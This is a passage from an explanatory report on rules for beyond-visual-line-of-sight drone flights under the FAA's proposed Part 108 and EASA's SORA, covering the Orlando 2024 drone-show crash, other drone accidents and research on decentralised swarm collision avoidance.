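Drones of up to 55 lb (25 kg) fly in the United States under an FAA rule called Part 107. Since 2021 it has allowed some flights over people, as Knobbe Martens' *Proposed FAA rule to allow drone operations beyond visual line of sight* explains. Operators have needed individual waivers and exemptions to fly beyond visual line of sight. The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (August 2025) proposes standing rules, known as Part 108, for such flights at low altitude. The rules would cover uses such as parcel delivery, farming and surveying, but not carrying passengers.

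Part 108 would create two kinds of approval. An operating permit would cover lower-risk services, with limits on weight, fleet size and the population below. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) gives the weight limits as 55 lb for delivery and 1,320 lb (about 600 kg) for agriculture. The agricultural limit is presumably higher because crop sprayers work over fields with almost nobody in them. An operating certificate would involve more scrutiny but allow larger, heavier or faster aircraft and bigger fleets, according to FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*. Amazon's MK30 exceeds the delivery limit even when empty, so it would need a certificate.

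The proposal also sorts the ground into five categories by population density and tightens the limits as density rises. DroneLife reports that permit holders could fly over areas up to Category 3, which includes suburbs, and would probably need a certificate for denser areas. The FAA defines Category 5, which includes big-city centres, as the area within half a mile of a map cell that contains at least 2,500 people. The proposal would ban flights over large open-air gatherings, including concerts and sporting events.

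*Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, by the drone industry's trade association AUVSI, describes a system in which manufacturers would declare that their aircraft meet industry standards. This is faster than having the FAA examine each design, but the protection depends on how demanding the standards are and whether anyone checks the declarations.

None of these provisions were in force on 3 December 2026. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs had been reviewing the final rule since 10 July. Congress had given the FAA until 7 December to issue it, 16 months after the proposal. The FAA had missed the deadline for the proposal by almost a year. The final rule may differ from the provisions described here.

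### Who gives way

The most disputed provision would give drones the right of way over crewed aircraft in some places. Ray (2026), in *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule*, lists four exceptions. A drone would have to give way:

- when the crewed aircraft broadcasts its position, through a transmitter called ADS-B Out or an approved alternative
- in Class B or C airspace, the controlled zones around busy airports
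- when the crewed aircraft is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport
- over Category 5 areas

Anywhere else, a pilot without a transmitter would have to avoid the drone. More than half of the comments in the original consultation concerned right of way, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*. Ray reports that many commenters expected confusion because the duty to yield would change from area to area, and some doubted that crewed aircraft could yield to drones in practice.

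A light aircraft at 50 m/s and a drone at 33 m/s approach each other head-on at 83 m/s. A pilot who first sees the drone 500 metres away has about six seconds to recognise it, judge its path and turn. A drone two metres across is hard to spot at that distance, especially against trees and houses.

However, requiring the drone to yield would not help if it couldn't detect an aircraft that sends no signal. To detect one, it would need cameras, radar or microphones that work at a useful range. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association had reason to doubt this technology and cited the Tolleson crane collisions in its comments on the proposal.

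The FAA responded to the dispute by reopening the consultation for two weeks in January 2026. It asked what alternatives to ADS-B Out could do and how much time they would take. One option raised was a portable transmitter for aircraft without installed equipment. It would make the aircraft detectable and give its pilot priority, which seems better than relying on the pilot's eyesight, but it would fail if the battery ran out without the pilot noticing.

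According to Ryan, a later report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning for communications and collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft. Those gaps matter more under a rule that depends on each aircraft having the other's location.

### How SORA grades a flight

European law divides drone operations into three categories: "open" for low-risk flights, "specific" for those with more risk, and "certified" for the riskiest. Operators in the specific category generally use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), unless a standard scenario already covers the flight. JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, wrote SORA, and EASA adopted an adapted form of version 2.5 in 2025.

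The operator begins by finding a ground-risk class. This part of EASA's table covers drones up to 8 metres across:

| People per km² | Up to 1 m and 25 m/s | Up to 3 m and 35 m/s | Up to 8 m and 75 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled ground, no outsiders | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Under 5 (large farm parcels) | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Under 50 (small farms) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Under 500 (homes on large lots) | 4 | 5 | 6 |
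| Under 5,000 (suburbs) | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Under 50,000 (dense city) | 6 | 7 | 8 |

A drone must fit both the size and the speed limits of its column. A cargo drone 2 metres across with a top speed of 33 m/s, about as fast as an MK30, belongs in the 3-metre column. It starts at class 6 over a suburb, class 4 over small farms and class 3 over large farm parcels. Each step down the populated rows multiplies the population density by ten and adds one to the class, so the class is roughly a logarithm of the risk.

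The relevant speed is the highest the drone can be commanded to fly. Planning to fly slower doesn't lower the starting class, because a drone that is out of control may exceed the planned speed. A top speed of 36 m/s would move the same drone into the next column and raise its class by one. An operator who thinks the table gives too high a class can calculate the drone's crash area and use that instead.

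Mass counts only in an exception for very light drones. A single drone that weighs 250 grams or less and flies no faster than 25 m/s starts at class 1 anywhere except over assemblies of people.

The most crowded part of the route sets the class for the whole area assessed, so a delivery that crosses 5 km of fields and ends in a suburb starts at class 6. Egis' *SORA 2.5 and the population density problem* reports that the drone operator FlyingBasket found that finer maps can inflate the class. Suppose 400 people live in one apartment block that fills a map cell 200 metres square. The density there is 10,000 per square kilometre, and the cargo drone moves up to class 7. If a coarser map averages the block with its surroundings over a square kilometre containing 2,000 people, the class stays at 6.

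EASA's guidance suggests a cell size for each flying height and tells users to smooth finer maps. For flights up to 500 feet, the suggested cell is 200 metres square, so the apartment block would still count. That seems right for a drone flying directly over the block, but less so for one that stays at the other end of the suburb.

### What a parachute is worth

Operators can lower the ground-risk class with mitigations. Roofs that shelter the people below can lower it by one or two points, as can restrictions on when and where the drone flies. Watching the ground during the flight can lower it by one point. Reducing the force of the impact, usually with a parachute, lowers it by one point at medium robustness and two at high. Each point cuts the risk by about 90 per cent, so two points cut it by about 99 per cent.

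Robustness combines how well a measure works with how good the evidence for it is, and the weaker of the two sets the result. An excellent parachute has low robustness and earns no points if the only evidence is the operator's own statement. EASA has to verify the design for the parachute to earn the full two points.

A parachute that slows a drone's fall from 30 m/s to 5 m/s cuts its impact energy 36-fold, whatever the drone weighs. But if the parachute takes two seconds to open, the drone falls about 20 metres first, so the parachute doesn't help when a drone fails while lowering a parcel into a yard.

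Wind can also blow a drone sideways as it descends by parachute. From 60 metres up, a drone descending at 5 m/s takes 12 seconds to land, and an 8 m/s wind would carry it 96 metres in that time. Operators who rely on a parachute therefore have to recalculate the ground-risk buffer, the strip of land around the flight area in which a failing drone should come down. In EASA's 2023 training slides, the buffer also allows for the system's latency, since the drone keeps moving until the parachute opens.

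A parachute also has to work when the drone's other systems fail. In July 2025 a police drone in Taylor, Michigan, crashed after what its maker called a rare communication failure between the battery and the aircraft, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *Taylor police drone crashes, department says online video is fake*. The drone had no parachute, and the department has since fitted them to its fleet. A parachute powered by the main battery might not have opened in that failure.

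### Adding the risk in the air

Air risk has four classes, from a, for airspace that crewed aircraft rarely use, to d, for the busiest airspace. The operator determines the class from altitude, airspace type, distance from airports and whether the land below is urban or rural. Outside class a, a drone flown beyond visual line of sight needs a way to detect and avoid other aircraft, and the required performance rises with the class.

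In class b, below 500 feet, EASA expects drones to avoid crewed aircraft mostly by descending rapidly to a height where none would fly. SORA grades air risk and ground risk separately, but such a descent can raise the ground risk, as when Amazon's MK30 hit the cart at Pendleton.

The ground and air classes together give the specific assurance and integrity level, or SAIL, which runs from I to VI. A higher SAIL means the operator needs stronger evidence that the drone will stay under control. For the cargo drone in class b airspace, the results are:

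| Ground below | No parachute | Parachute worth 1 point | Parachute worth 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suburb | Class 6, SAIL V | Class 5, SAIL IV | Class 4, SAIL III |
| Small farms | Class 4, SAIL III | Class 3, SAIL II | Class 2, SAIL II |
| Large farm parcels | Class 3, SAIL II | Class 2, SAIL II | Class 1, SAIL II |

At SAIL V or VI, EASA has to issue a type certificate for the drone, the kind of approval an airliner design needs. At SAIL IV, it issues a less extensive design verification report. At SAIL III and below, the national authority may accept the designer's own statement that the aircraft complies. A good parachute could therefore save the maker of the suburban drone a lot of time and money.

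Because the two-point parachute lets the designer vouch for most of the aircraft, more of the safety case depends on the parachute working. If the parachute is less reliable than the assessment assumed, a drone with weaker evidence of its safety is flying over the same number of people.

In busier class c airspace, SAIL can't fall below IV. A one-point parachute still lowers the suburban drone's SAIL, but a second point doesn't lower it further, and over farmland no parachute lowers the SAIL. In class d airspace, every flight is at SAIL VI.

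SORA also covers drones that leave their approved area. The operator has to examine the land the drone could reach in three minutes at top speed, which for this drone is 33 m/s × 180 s = 5,940 metres. A flight over farmland 4 km from a town may need stronger containment than the same flight in open country, because a runaway drone could reach the town.

Under the American proposal, the operator of the suburban cargo flight could apply for a permit and rely on the manufacturer's declaration if the drone weighed less than 55 lb and the suburb counted as Category 3. In Europe, the same drone without a parachute or other mitigation would need a type certificate. The European approach requires far more evidence before the first delivery, but the published details don't establish which approach would prevent more accidents.

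### One person supervising many drones

The FAA's proposed Part 108 would largely do away with the pilot. DroneXL's *New FAA drone rules Part 108 explained* (2025) quotes the FAA as writing that the pilot's role "has and will continue to decrease" as drones become more autonomous. A supervisor would check that the automation was working properly. The FAA would assess plans to fly several drones at once case by case, according to FLYING. EASA also accepts in its guidance that a highly automated drone may fly with no means for a remote pilot to intervene.

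One person can supervise many drones as long as their problems arise separately. Suppose a supervisor watches 20 drones, each of which needs a decision once every ten hours, and each decision takes two minutes. In an average hour, the supervisor gets two alerts and spends four minutes on them, so a new alert has about a 7 per cent chance of arriving while the supervisor is dealing with another.

If a rain shower leaves all 20 drones needing help at once, however, the last one waits 38 minutes for the supervisor. The average workload doesn't reflect this delay. The drones would need to handle such a shared failure on their own, and the supervisor would be more useful for slower decisions, such as holding departures after a crash like the first one at Tolleson.

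EASA recommends that operators who fly several drones in relation to one another, as in a light show, look for common-mode failures. It also expects busy operators to have a plan for keeping their own drones apart. SORA does not yet grade the risk of two drones colliding, and EASA leaves this to a future revision.

### The police drone in Nottinghamshire

Even a drone with its own pilot can fail too quickly for the pilot to help. At about 4.23 a.m. on 1 June 2026, a police drone searching for suspects in West Bridgford, Nottinghamshire, fell about 380 feet (116 metres) onto a residential road. The drone, a DJI Matrice 300, weighed more than 7 kg. The British news site UKNIP (2026) reported these findings, which the Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) published on 12 November.

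The drone had been in the air for just over four minutes when the controller displayed an instruction to land and check the sleeves that lock the motor arms. The pilot began to fly it back from 355 metres away. Nine seconds later, the controller displayed a propulsion fault and an instruction to make a forced landing. The drone spun out of control, scattered wreckage over about 20 metres of road and threw its batteries onto a footpath. It injured nobody, but investigators warned that it could have killed someone.

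Nine seconds was too little time to save the aircraft, because flying 355 metres would have required an average speed of 39 m/s and descending straight down at an assumed 5 m/s would have taken 23 seconds. A 7 kg drone falling 116 metres without air resistance would hit the ground with about 8 kJ of energy, nearly 13 times that of the 50 kg warehouse cart at 5 m/s.

The cause was mechanical. The Matrice 300's arms fold for transport, and a twist-to-lock collar holds each one open in flight (AAIB, *DJI Matrice 300*, 2022). The rear right collar had come off its thread, and DJI concluded that nobody had secured the arm correctly. The pilot had put the arms in position at the start of his shift, but the force's checklist did not require him to check the locks before each flight.

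The problem was already known. Three Matrice 300s crashed in England in 2021 in similar circumstances, according to UKNIP. AAIB (2022) reported that in Chester a motor arm folded just after launch, apparently because it had not locked. After the Nottinghamshire crash, the police force made it compulsory to check every collar and, where possible, to have a second person repeat the check.

A collar check that takes less than a minute would probably have prevented the accident. No learned model or decision by the drone was involved, and AI would not have made the fall any less dangerous. Under SORA, such checks are part of the operating procedures that an operator has to maintain. The ground-risk class only indicates how serious missing one would be.

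### Where learned software fits

SORA's ground-risk table does not account for the kind of software that flies the drone. A drone with hand-written obstacle avoidance and one with a neural network get the same class if they have the same size, speed and route. The weight limits and population categories in Part 108 don't depend on the software either. This is reasonable for estimating what a crash would do.

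Software affects how often drones crash. Under SORA, operators address crash frequency through 17 safety objectives, including ones for design, maintenance, human error and bad weather, and through separate requirements for detecting other aircraft. Under Part 108, much would depend on the industry standards that manufacturers declare they meet. For a learned obstacle detector, useful standards would cover which scenes its developer tested, how it performs in unfamiliar ones, and what happens when it gives a wrong result with high confidence.

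Flight testing alone can't supply the missing evidence. By the 3/n rule from the previous section, an operator would need three million flight hours without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that the death rate is below one per million hours. A software update can also change the crash rate, as it did at Pendleton, without changing the ground-risk class. Flight hours logged before the update are then weaker evidence of the drone's safety.

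An hourly target also doesn't account for whether failures happen together. A hundred crashes spread over a year and a hundred on one afternoon give the same annual rate, but a faulty update to a shared fleet would produce the second pattern. The target also permits more deaths as flight hours increase. If each delivery took a quarter of an hour, Amazon's goal of 500 million deliveries a year would mean 125 million flight hours. A service of that size could kill 124 people on the ground every year and still meet the European target.

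That target doesn't count injuries that people survive. SORA measures harm in deaths because authorities record them reliably, which makes the rate easier to calculate. This excludes accidents like one in Kent in August 2025, when a 4 kg police drone hit an overhead cable that its pilot had missed and seriously injured a child's hand, according to UKNIP's *Child Injured by Police Drone After Pilot Misses Overhead Cable*.

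## The Orlando drone show of 2024

On 21 December 2024, dozens of the about 500 drones in a holiday light show crashed at Lake Eola in downtown Orlando, Florida. One hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest, and he needed open-heart surgery. He survived, so his injury would not count under the European target either.

The drones flew as a centrally planned swarm, in which each aircraft follows a path that a computer on the ground worked out beforehand. They carried no AI to decide where to fly, unlike drones in swarms that choose their paths onboard. The accident is still the clearest public record of a coordinated fleet failing, because investigators recovered memory cards from more than 40 drones and could compare the data with the planned paths.

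### How a drone show works

Designers draw the show as an animation, and software converts it into a flight path for each drone, listing positions and times. The software also simulates the show to check that no two drones come too close. On the day, the crew lays the drones out in a grid and sends each one its path over a wireless network. After launch, each drone follows its path using satellite navigation, often with a correction signal that reduces the position error from metres to centimetres.

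The drones have little or no ability to sense each other. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2026), which covers large shows at a site near Blue Ridge, Texas, requires any installed obstacle sensors to work but doesn't require drones to have them. The flight plan keeps the drones apart, so each drone has to start in the right place with the right path.

Orlando's show flew 498 drones, which form 498 × 497 ÷ 2 = 123,753 pairs that could collide. Most pairs never come near each other, but a pilot can't watch all the ones that do. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of drones. The Texas waiver allows up to 18,825 drones, about 38 times as many as in Orlando, which form about 177 million pairs. A computer can check the planned paths of every pair for collisions before the show, but the results don't apply if the drones fly different paths.

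### Green lights before the launch

Sky Elements, a Texas company, ran the Orlando show with Uvify IFO drones, which weigh 2.18 lb (about 1 kg) and measure 27 cm across. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, about five drones did not accept their launch data in the last minutes before the launch. The crew worked on the Wi-Fi access points and had all 500 drones connected about five minutes before showtime, then rebooted the whole fleet. Two drones still showed a fault, so the crew removed them. Everything else showed green, and the countdown began.

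However, nobody had sent the drones the file with their final flight paths. They rose in uneven layers, shifted position and height to form the first picture, and began to collide.

In its final report, published on 15 September 2026, the NTSB gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to position the show's centre over the launch site. According to *NTSB* (2026), a summary by the Orlando radio station WDBO, someone had entered a show centre about 5 metres from the intended location. The software then assigned drones to the wrong paths, and several crossed during takeoff.

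The two explanations may be compatible. Most of the drones completed the show, so they evidently had some flight data and may have been flying an earlier version with the wrong centre. This is a guess, and WDBO's summary doesn't mention the missing file. According to the summary, a change to the show centre reached only 498 of the 500 drones. If the other two were the ones the crew removed, that mismatch did no harm.

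The green lights did not reveal that the drones had the wrong paths. A better test would have each drone report a short code calculated from its stored file, and the ground computer would arm the fleet only if every code matched the final version's. The computer could also compare each drone's position on the ground with its planned starting point. That check would have shown a 5-metre error in the centre on all 498 drones.

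Australian investigators found a similar gap between what a display shows and what a pilot notices. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Docklands drone swarm accident highlights importance of system knowledge, active alerting* reports that the control software at a Melbourne show could not actively alert the pilot when the wind exceeded the limit. The operator also had no system to ensure that its pilots could use all the software's features.

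### How far the show moved

If all the drones fly 5 metres too far east, the distances between them stay the same, so the offset alone doesn't make them collide. The danger comes when the software matches drones to paths.

Suppose 500 drones stand in 25 columns of 20, with the columns 1 metre apart, and the software assigns each drone the nearest free starting point. If the starting points are 5 metres too far east, the 20 easternmost columns are assigned the points where they already stand, which belong to a different part of the formation. The five westernmost columns get the points left over on the eastern side, 25 metres away, so 100 drones have to cross the path of the other 400. The real software may use another rule, but this example shows how a uniform error can produce crossing paths.

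The show's heading was also wrong by about 7 degrees, which is how far the hour hand of a clock moves in 14 minutes. Rotating a show by an angle θ moves a point at distance r from the centre by:

d = 2r × sin(θ/2)

For θ = 7° and r = 100 metres, d is about 12 metres. A drone 10 metres from the centre moves only 1.2 metres, so a crew that checked only the drones near the centre might see nothing wrong.

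WDBO reports that the misalignment brought the show about 18 metres closer to the spectators. Rotation alone would move a point 18 metres if the point were 147 metres from the centre. If the 5-metre error in the centre's position were in the same direction, the point would need to be only 106 metres from the centre.

### A fence that moved with the show

A geofence is a boundary stored in software that triggers a set response when a machine reaches it. At a drone show, the "hard" fence typically switches off the motors of any drone that reaches it. The fence's margin is how far a drone can stray beyond the planned flight area before its motors stop. Twelve days before the show, Sky Elements had reduced this margin from 5 metres to 1 metre, but the pilot's laptop still had the old setting, which put the fence 4 metres closer to the crowd.

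The wrong heading made the fence less protective than the wrong margin did. According to the NTSB, the 7-degree rotation left the hard fence too close to the audience. The fence had moved with the show, so this was a common-mode failure in which one wrong number displaced both the drones and the boundary meant to contain them. A fence plotted separately from surveyed points around the lake would have stayed in place.

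According to flight data in FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026), the drone that hit the boy climbed to about 138 feet (42 metres), hovered briefly and then came down. It reached up to 66 mph (29.5 m/s) before it crossed the fence, and its last recorded speed was about 45 mph (20 m/s). At its top speed, it would cover the extra 4 metres in about a seventh of a second.

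The top speed also suggests that the propellers were still driving the drone. Without air resistance, a drone falling 42 metres from a hover would reach only 28.7 m/s (64 mph), and air slows a light drone considerably. The drone's later loss of speed is consistent with the fence cutting the motors as designed, although speed readings from a damaged, tumbling drone may be inaccurate.

At 20 m/s the drone carried about 200 joules, a third of the energy of the 50 kg warehouse cart at 5 m/s, but it was small and hard and had spinning blades. The boy's mother said a blade had cut his mouth and the drone had left an imprint on his chest, according to ABC News' *FAA probes holiday drone show accident that injured a boy in Florida*.

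A drone keeps moving after its motors stop, so the empty strip beyond the fence matters more than a few metres of fence margin. Without air resistance, a drone flying level at 20 m/s, 42 metres up, would fall for 2.9 seconds and travel another 59 metres horizontally. The Texas waiver requires operators to size the strip with a similar calculation from the show's maximum height, the drones' speed and the tailwind, and then add a safety factor.

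It also requires an inner "soft" fence, at least 5 feet (1.5 metres) outside the flight area, that triggers a drone's return or landing. This should help with a drone that drifts slowly in the wind, but a drone flying at 29.5 m/s would cross 5 feet in a twentieth of a second, too fast to turn back.

A drone can fall outside the cleared area even when its geofence works, as happened in Durham, England, on 29 March 2025. One Uvify IFO in a swarm of 540 climbed out of formation to 196 metres (AAIB, 2025). Its motors cut out automatically, and it fell into a hedge 50 metres beyond the cleared area, which extended 60 metres past the flight area on every side. Vibration, possibly from a worn motor, had caused a false altitude estimate that showed the drone descending, so it applied thrust to climb.

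A fence of this kind normally relies on the drone's own position estimate, so a fault that sends the drone off course can also delay the cut-off. In Durham, however, the fault affected only one drone in the swarm, whereas the setup errors in Orlando applied across the fleet.

### The decision to let the show continue

After the collisions, the pilot watched the remaining drones and the telemetry they sent back. He decided that continuing the show was safer than pausing it, because of the steps involved in a pause, the planned flight paths and the difficulty of recovering drones in the air. The rest of the fleet finished the show and landed without further incident.

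FOX 35 reported that 43 drones were lost. That matches the number recovered, since the company found 42 and the police found one, but five more apparently fell into the lake. The total lost may therefore have been 48, nearly one in ten of the drones in the show.

The decision probably did not cause the boy's injury, since the drone that hit him was in the air for less than a minute. The best chance to prevent the injury came at liftoff, when the layers rose unevenly. The drones were still low, near the launch site and away from most of the crowd. Landing them immediately might have damaged many of them but would have been much safer for the audience. The pilot would have had to recognise the problem and order the landing within seconds.

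There was a reasonable case for continuing after the collisions. The surviving drones had got through the takeoff, the animation was designed to keep them apart, and a sudden stop could have sent them along untested paths. But the pilot couldn't yet know why so many drones had fallen, and the whole show was still 18 metres too close to the spectators. The uneventful ending doesn't show that continuing was the right choice, because risky choices often turn out well. If a pilot who had flown about 300 shows in three years considered the abort procedure more dangerous than a failing show, the procedure was inadequate.

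The Texas waiver now takes much of this decision away from the pilot. If five or more drones behave abnormally, the pilot has to hold the show and land them. All the drones in the show have to land immediately if three reach the hard fence, one catches fire in flight, or two collide without triggering the normal emergency response. The Orlando show would have passed the five-drone limit almost at once.

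A fixed limit of five abnormal drones is much stricter for a large fleet. Suppose each drone has a one in a thousand chance of behaving abnormally during a show. A fleet of 500 would reach the limit about once in 6,000 shows, whereas a fleet of 18,825 would average about 19 abnormal drones per show and reach it almost every time. Drones that land as designed, for example because of a low battery, don't count towards the limit, but the operator of the larger fleet still needs either far more reliable drones or an abort procedure it can use routinely.

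### Bringing down hundreds of drones

The simplest command is to hover. If all the drones stop at the same instant, they keep their planned spacing. But if one drone flying at 5 m/s receives the command 0.3 seconds after its neighbour, it travels an extra 1.5 metres, possibly enough to hit the neighbour. Sending the stop time in advance would help, because each drone could then stop by its own clock.

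The drones can hover only until their batteries run down. To land safely, they need descent paths that don't cross. Straight lines from a picture in the sky to a grid on the ground will often cross, so the software has to plan the return as carefully as the show. For a ten-minute show with a separate set of return paths for every ten seconds, 498 drones would need about 30,000 paths.

The drones also have to land in stages. Suppose 450 drones hover in nine layers of 50, and each layer starts down ten seconds after the one below it. The top layer waits 80 seconds, so its drones need enough battery for the wait as well as the flight home. If all the layers came down together, drones could land on others that had not cleared the grid.

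The Orlando show exposed a weakness of return paths computed in advance, which are probably wrong if the show's centre and heading are wrong. A vertical descent from each drone's current position doesn't depend on the plan, but the ground below must be clear, and drones stacked above one another must descend in order. Over Lake Eola, many of the drones would have landed in the water. The expense of losing them gives an operator a reason to hesitate, but keeping them away from a crowd matters much more.

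Switching off all the motors is the last resort. It needs no paths or timing, but it makes every drone fall, so it is safe only if the empty zone is wide enough for all of them to land inside it.

### What the company and the FAA changed

The city cancelled the second show that evening. The FAA suspended Sky Elements' waiver to fly shows, pending the investigations, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Missing flight path file led to loss of control*. The agency later approved the company's flights again. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) allows the company to fly above 400 feet, and the Texas waiver, signed in August 2026, permits large night shows.

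Sky Elements first proposed more setup time, more pilot training and an on-call system in which a chief pilot or deputy confirms that the crew has completed every step. It has since added a second certified pilot at every show, signed checklists, independent checks of the show's settings, larger safety zones and locked flight settings. The family sued the company and the city, and a confidential proposed settlement still needs a judge's approval, according to court records.

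Time pressure seems to have contributed. The pilot told investigators that "another 5–10 minutes of pushback" and one more run through the checklist might have made the difference. Sky Elements agreed with the NTSB's findings and said that its procedures "were not followed that night". According to WDBO, the NTSB also found that the company had no formal process for someone else to verify the critical settings. Without that check, even a careful pilot could enter a wrong heading and not catch it.

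The Texas waiver requires a second certified pilot to agree to the final plan and sign the checklist. Any change that could affect the show's direction, flight area or fences requires a new checklist. For one class of drone, a "Virtual Co-Pilot" process from the company's handbook can replace the second pilot.

A second pilot's signature helps only if that pilot checks something different, because two pilots who look at the same green lights will make the same mistake. One of them could carry a separate satellite receiver to two corners of the launch grid and compare the readings with the plan. That would reveal both a misplaced centre and a wrong heading, provided the receiver were accurate enough and the corners far enough apart. If the corners were 30 metres apart, a 7-degree heading error would shift one relative to the other by about 3.7 metres, which a receiver accurate to a few centimetres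 would detect.

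## Drones and boats that coordinate among themselves

In decentralised coordination, each drone or boat plans its own path during the trip using information about its neighbours, rather than following a central plan as in the Orlando show. The group can keep going after losing a member or a ground station because no central planner has to stay in contact with every machine. But the group's safety depends on each machine having roughly accurate positions for the others.

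### Hearing, seeing and learning

Most commonly, each drone broadcasts its position and speed by radio several times a second, and the others steer around it. This works beyond the range of a camera, but it needs accurate positions, synchronized clocks and enough bandwidth for all the messages. *Latent Semantic State Estimation for Reliable Swarming of UAVs under Intermittent Connectivity* (2026) treats lost contact as expected in real fleets, because signals weaken with distance and reflect off surfaces at low altitude. A drone acts on old positions when messages arrive late, and it may not know that a neighbour is there if they stop.

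A camera or lidar measures a neighbour's position directly, so lost messages don't matter. However, the sensor needs a clear view, and a forward-facing camera can't see a drone approaching from behind. Neither sensor shows where the neighbour plans to go next. In *Communication-Free Collective Navigation for a Swarm of UAVs*, Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026) flew five drones, each carrying a lidar, indoors and outdoors. The group followed a leader without exchanging any messages.

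Choi and colleagues steered their drones with a learned policy, a neural network that turns sensor readings into movement commands. A learned policy can replace hand-written rules about which vehicle gives way, and it can use radio messages, camera images or both. If every message in its training arrived on time, its response to late messages is hard to predict.

In the best-known outdoor work, a team from Zhejiang University flew a swarm of drones through dense forest in 2022. The drones relied on radio communication to avoid one another and averaged only about 2 m/s.

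### How far a drone moves before its message arrives

Suppose two drones fly straight at each other at 10 m/s each. Each broadcasts its position every 100 ms, and the radio link adds a 200 ms delay, so a ground computer would be using positions up to 300 ms old. The gap shrinks at 20 m/s, so the computer would overestimate it by up to 20 × 0.3 = 6 metres. Losing one message from each drone would add another 2 metres.

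A drone in the air can estimate the gap a little more accurately because it has its own current position. Only its neighbour's position is old, so the error is up to 3 metres, plus 1 metre for each lost message. If both drones brake at 5 m/s², each needs 10 metres to stop, so they must start braking at least 20 metres apart. A drone using the old position should therefore brake when the gap appears to be 23 metres, plus room for its own response time and the size of the aircraft.

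If the message includes speed and direction, the receiver can estimate where the neighbour is now. The remaining error comes from any change in the neighbour's motion since it sent the message:

error = ½aτ²

Here a is the neighbour's acceleration and τ is the age of the message. At 5 m/s², the prediction is off by about 0.2 metres after 0.3 s but 10 metres after 2 s, so it works well only for short delays.

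Some planners tolerate only short delays. In simulations, *RVC-NMPC* (2025), a method for avoiding collisions in fast flight, worked with delays of up to 50 ms and with as few as ten updates a second. Longer delays require a larger safety distance around each drone, which makes tight formations impossible.

### When two drones change their plans at once

Drones can share their planned paths as well as their positions. But if two drones choose new paths 10 ms apart, neither has received the other's plan, and the paths may cross.

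In *Robust MADER* (Kondo, Tordesillas and colleagues, 2022), each drone announces a new path but keeps flying the old one for a short time. During this "delay check", it checks incoming messages for conflicting plans. If it finds one, it discards the new path and tries again. The check prevents collisions as long as it lasts longer than the slowest message takes to arrive.

They simulated ten drones swapping places across a circle, with 100 runs for each planner and delay. The table gives the percentage of runs with a collision:

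| Planner | No added delay | 50 ms added | 100 ms added |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGO-Swarm | 64% | 84% | 84% |
| MADER, without the delay check | 15% | 38% | 42% |
| Robust MADER | 0% | 0% | 0% |

MADER had collisions even in the first column because the simulation computer caused small delays of its own. The delay check also slowed the drones. With 100 ms of added delay, the average trip took about 10.4 seconds, compared with 6.3 for MADER.

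Kondo and colleagues then flew six real drones at up to 3.4 m/s, making five flights of about a minute with each planner. A separate safety system detected seven potential collisions with MADER and none with Robust MADER. The flights were short, but their results agree with the simulations, and the cause of the potential collisions is clear.

### Eight drones sent to the same point

*Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) describes a test of how a group of drones responds when all of them receive a bad order. Eight drones were following a target outdoors when the ground station ordered them all to the same latitude, longitude and height. All eight braked in time to avoid colliding.

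Every half second, each drone calculated a box containing everywhere it could reach in the next four seconds, given its current motion and a position error of 1.5 metres. It broadcast the box, and each receiver checked whether the box overlapped its own. If so, the receiver braked and hovered until a person on the ground sent an all-clear. The check worked as a runtime monitor because it did not depend on why the drones were heading for the same point.

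Broadcasting a box helps with delay because the box covers the drone's movement over the next few seconds, whereas a position is out of date as soon as the drone moves. However, boxes can cause false alarms. In an example from Phillips and colleagues, two drones' boxes overlapped when computed in a millisecond, but more precise boxes computed in 50 ms did not.

The delays were much longer than those in the worked example. Messages took 0.3 to 0.6 seconds on average in one eight-drone flight, and the slowest in later flights took 2.8 seconds. A box that arrives 2.8 seconds late covers only the next 1.2 seconds, but a drone flying at 10 m/s and braking at 5 m/s² needs 2 seconds to stop. Robust MADER would also work badly with these radios, because its check would have to last more than 2.8 seconds, and a drone at 10 m/s would travel more than 28 metres on its old path in that time.

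Phillips and colleagues calculated that each drone's small computer could check almost 4,000 neighbours, but the radio network would fail with far fewer drones. If each message occupied a shared channel for 5 ms, for example, 100 drones would use up the entire half second.

The experiments covered 140 flights by individual drones, including six flights of the full group of eight. That is a lot for this field. Phillips and colleagues surveyed 330 papers on groups of robots and found that 8 per cent included outdoor tests and only 1 per cent tested more than three drones outdoors.

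*SwarmNxt* (2026) describes another test, in which six drones started in a circle and swapped places, disturbing one another's air as they met in the middle. Their software allowed speeds of up to 10 m/s. They had no collisions in about two hours of flight, although 0.2 per cent of messages were lost and others arrived late. By the 3/n rule, two hours without a collision is compatible with a long-run rate of up to 1.5 collisions an hour, so the test mainly shows that the system works and is too short to show that collisions are rare.

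### Six drones at a narrow gate

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning vision-based agile flight via differentiable physics*, trained drones to avoid one another by sight. Their training program uses the simulator's equations to calculate how a small change in a command would affect the rest of the flight, then adjusts the neural network directly instead of relying on trial and error. It penalises flying at the wrong speed, approaching obstacles and moving jerkily. Other drones appear in the simulation as spherical obstacles, and the program does not reward cooperation.

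In the real test, three drones on each side of a gate had to swap sides, and the gate was too small for all six to pass at once. All of them got through. According to the preprint *Back to Newton's Laws* (2024), some drones waited, some followed others, and some backed away to let oncoming drones pass. In simulated tests, the method succeeded about as often as the communicating planner from the forest work.

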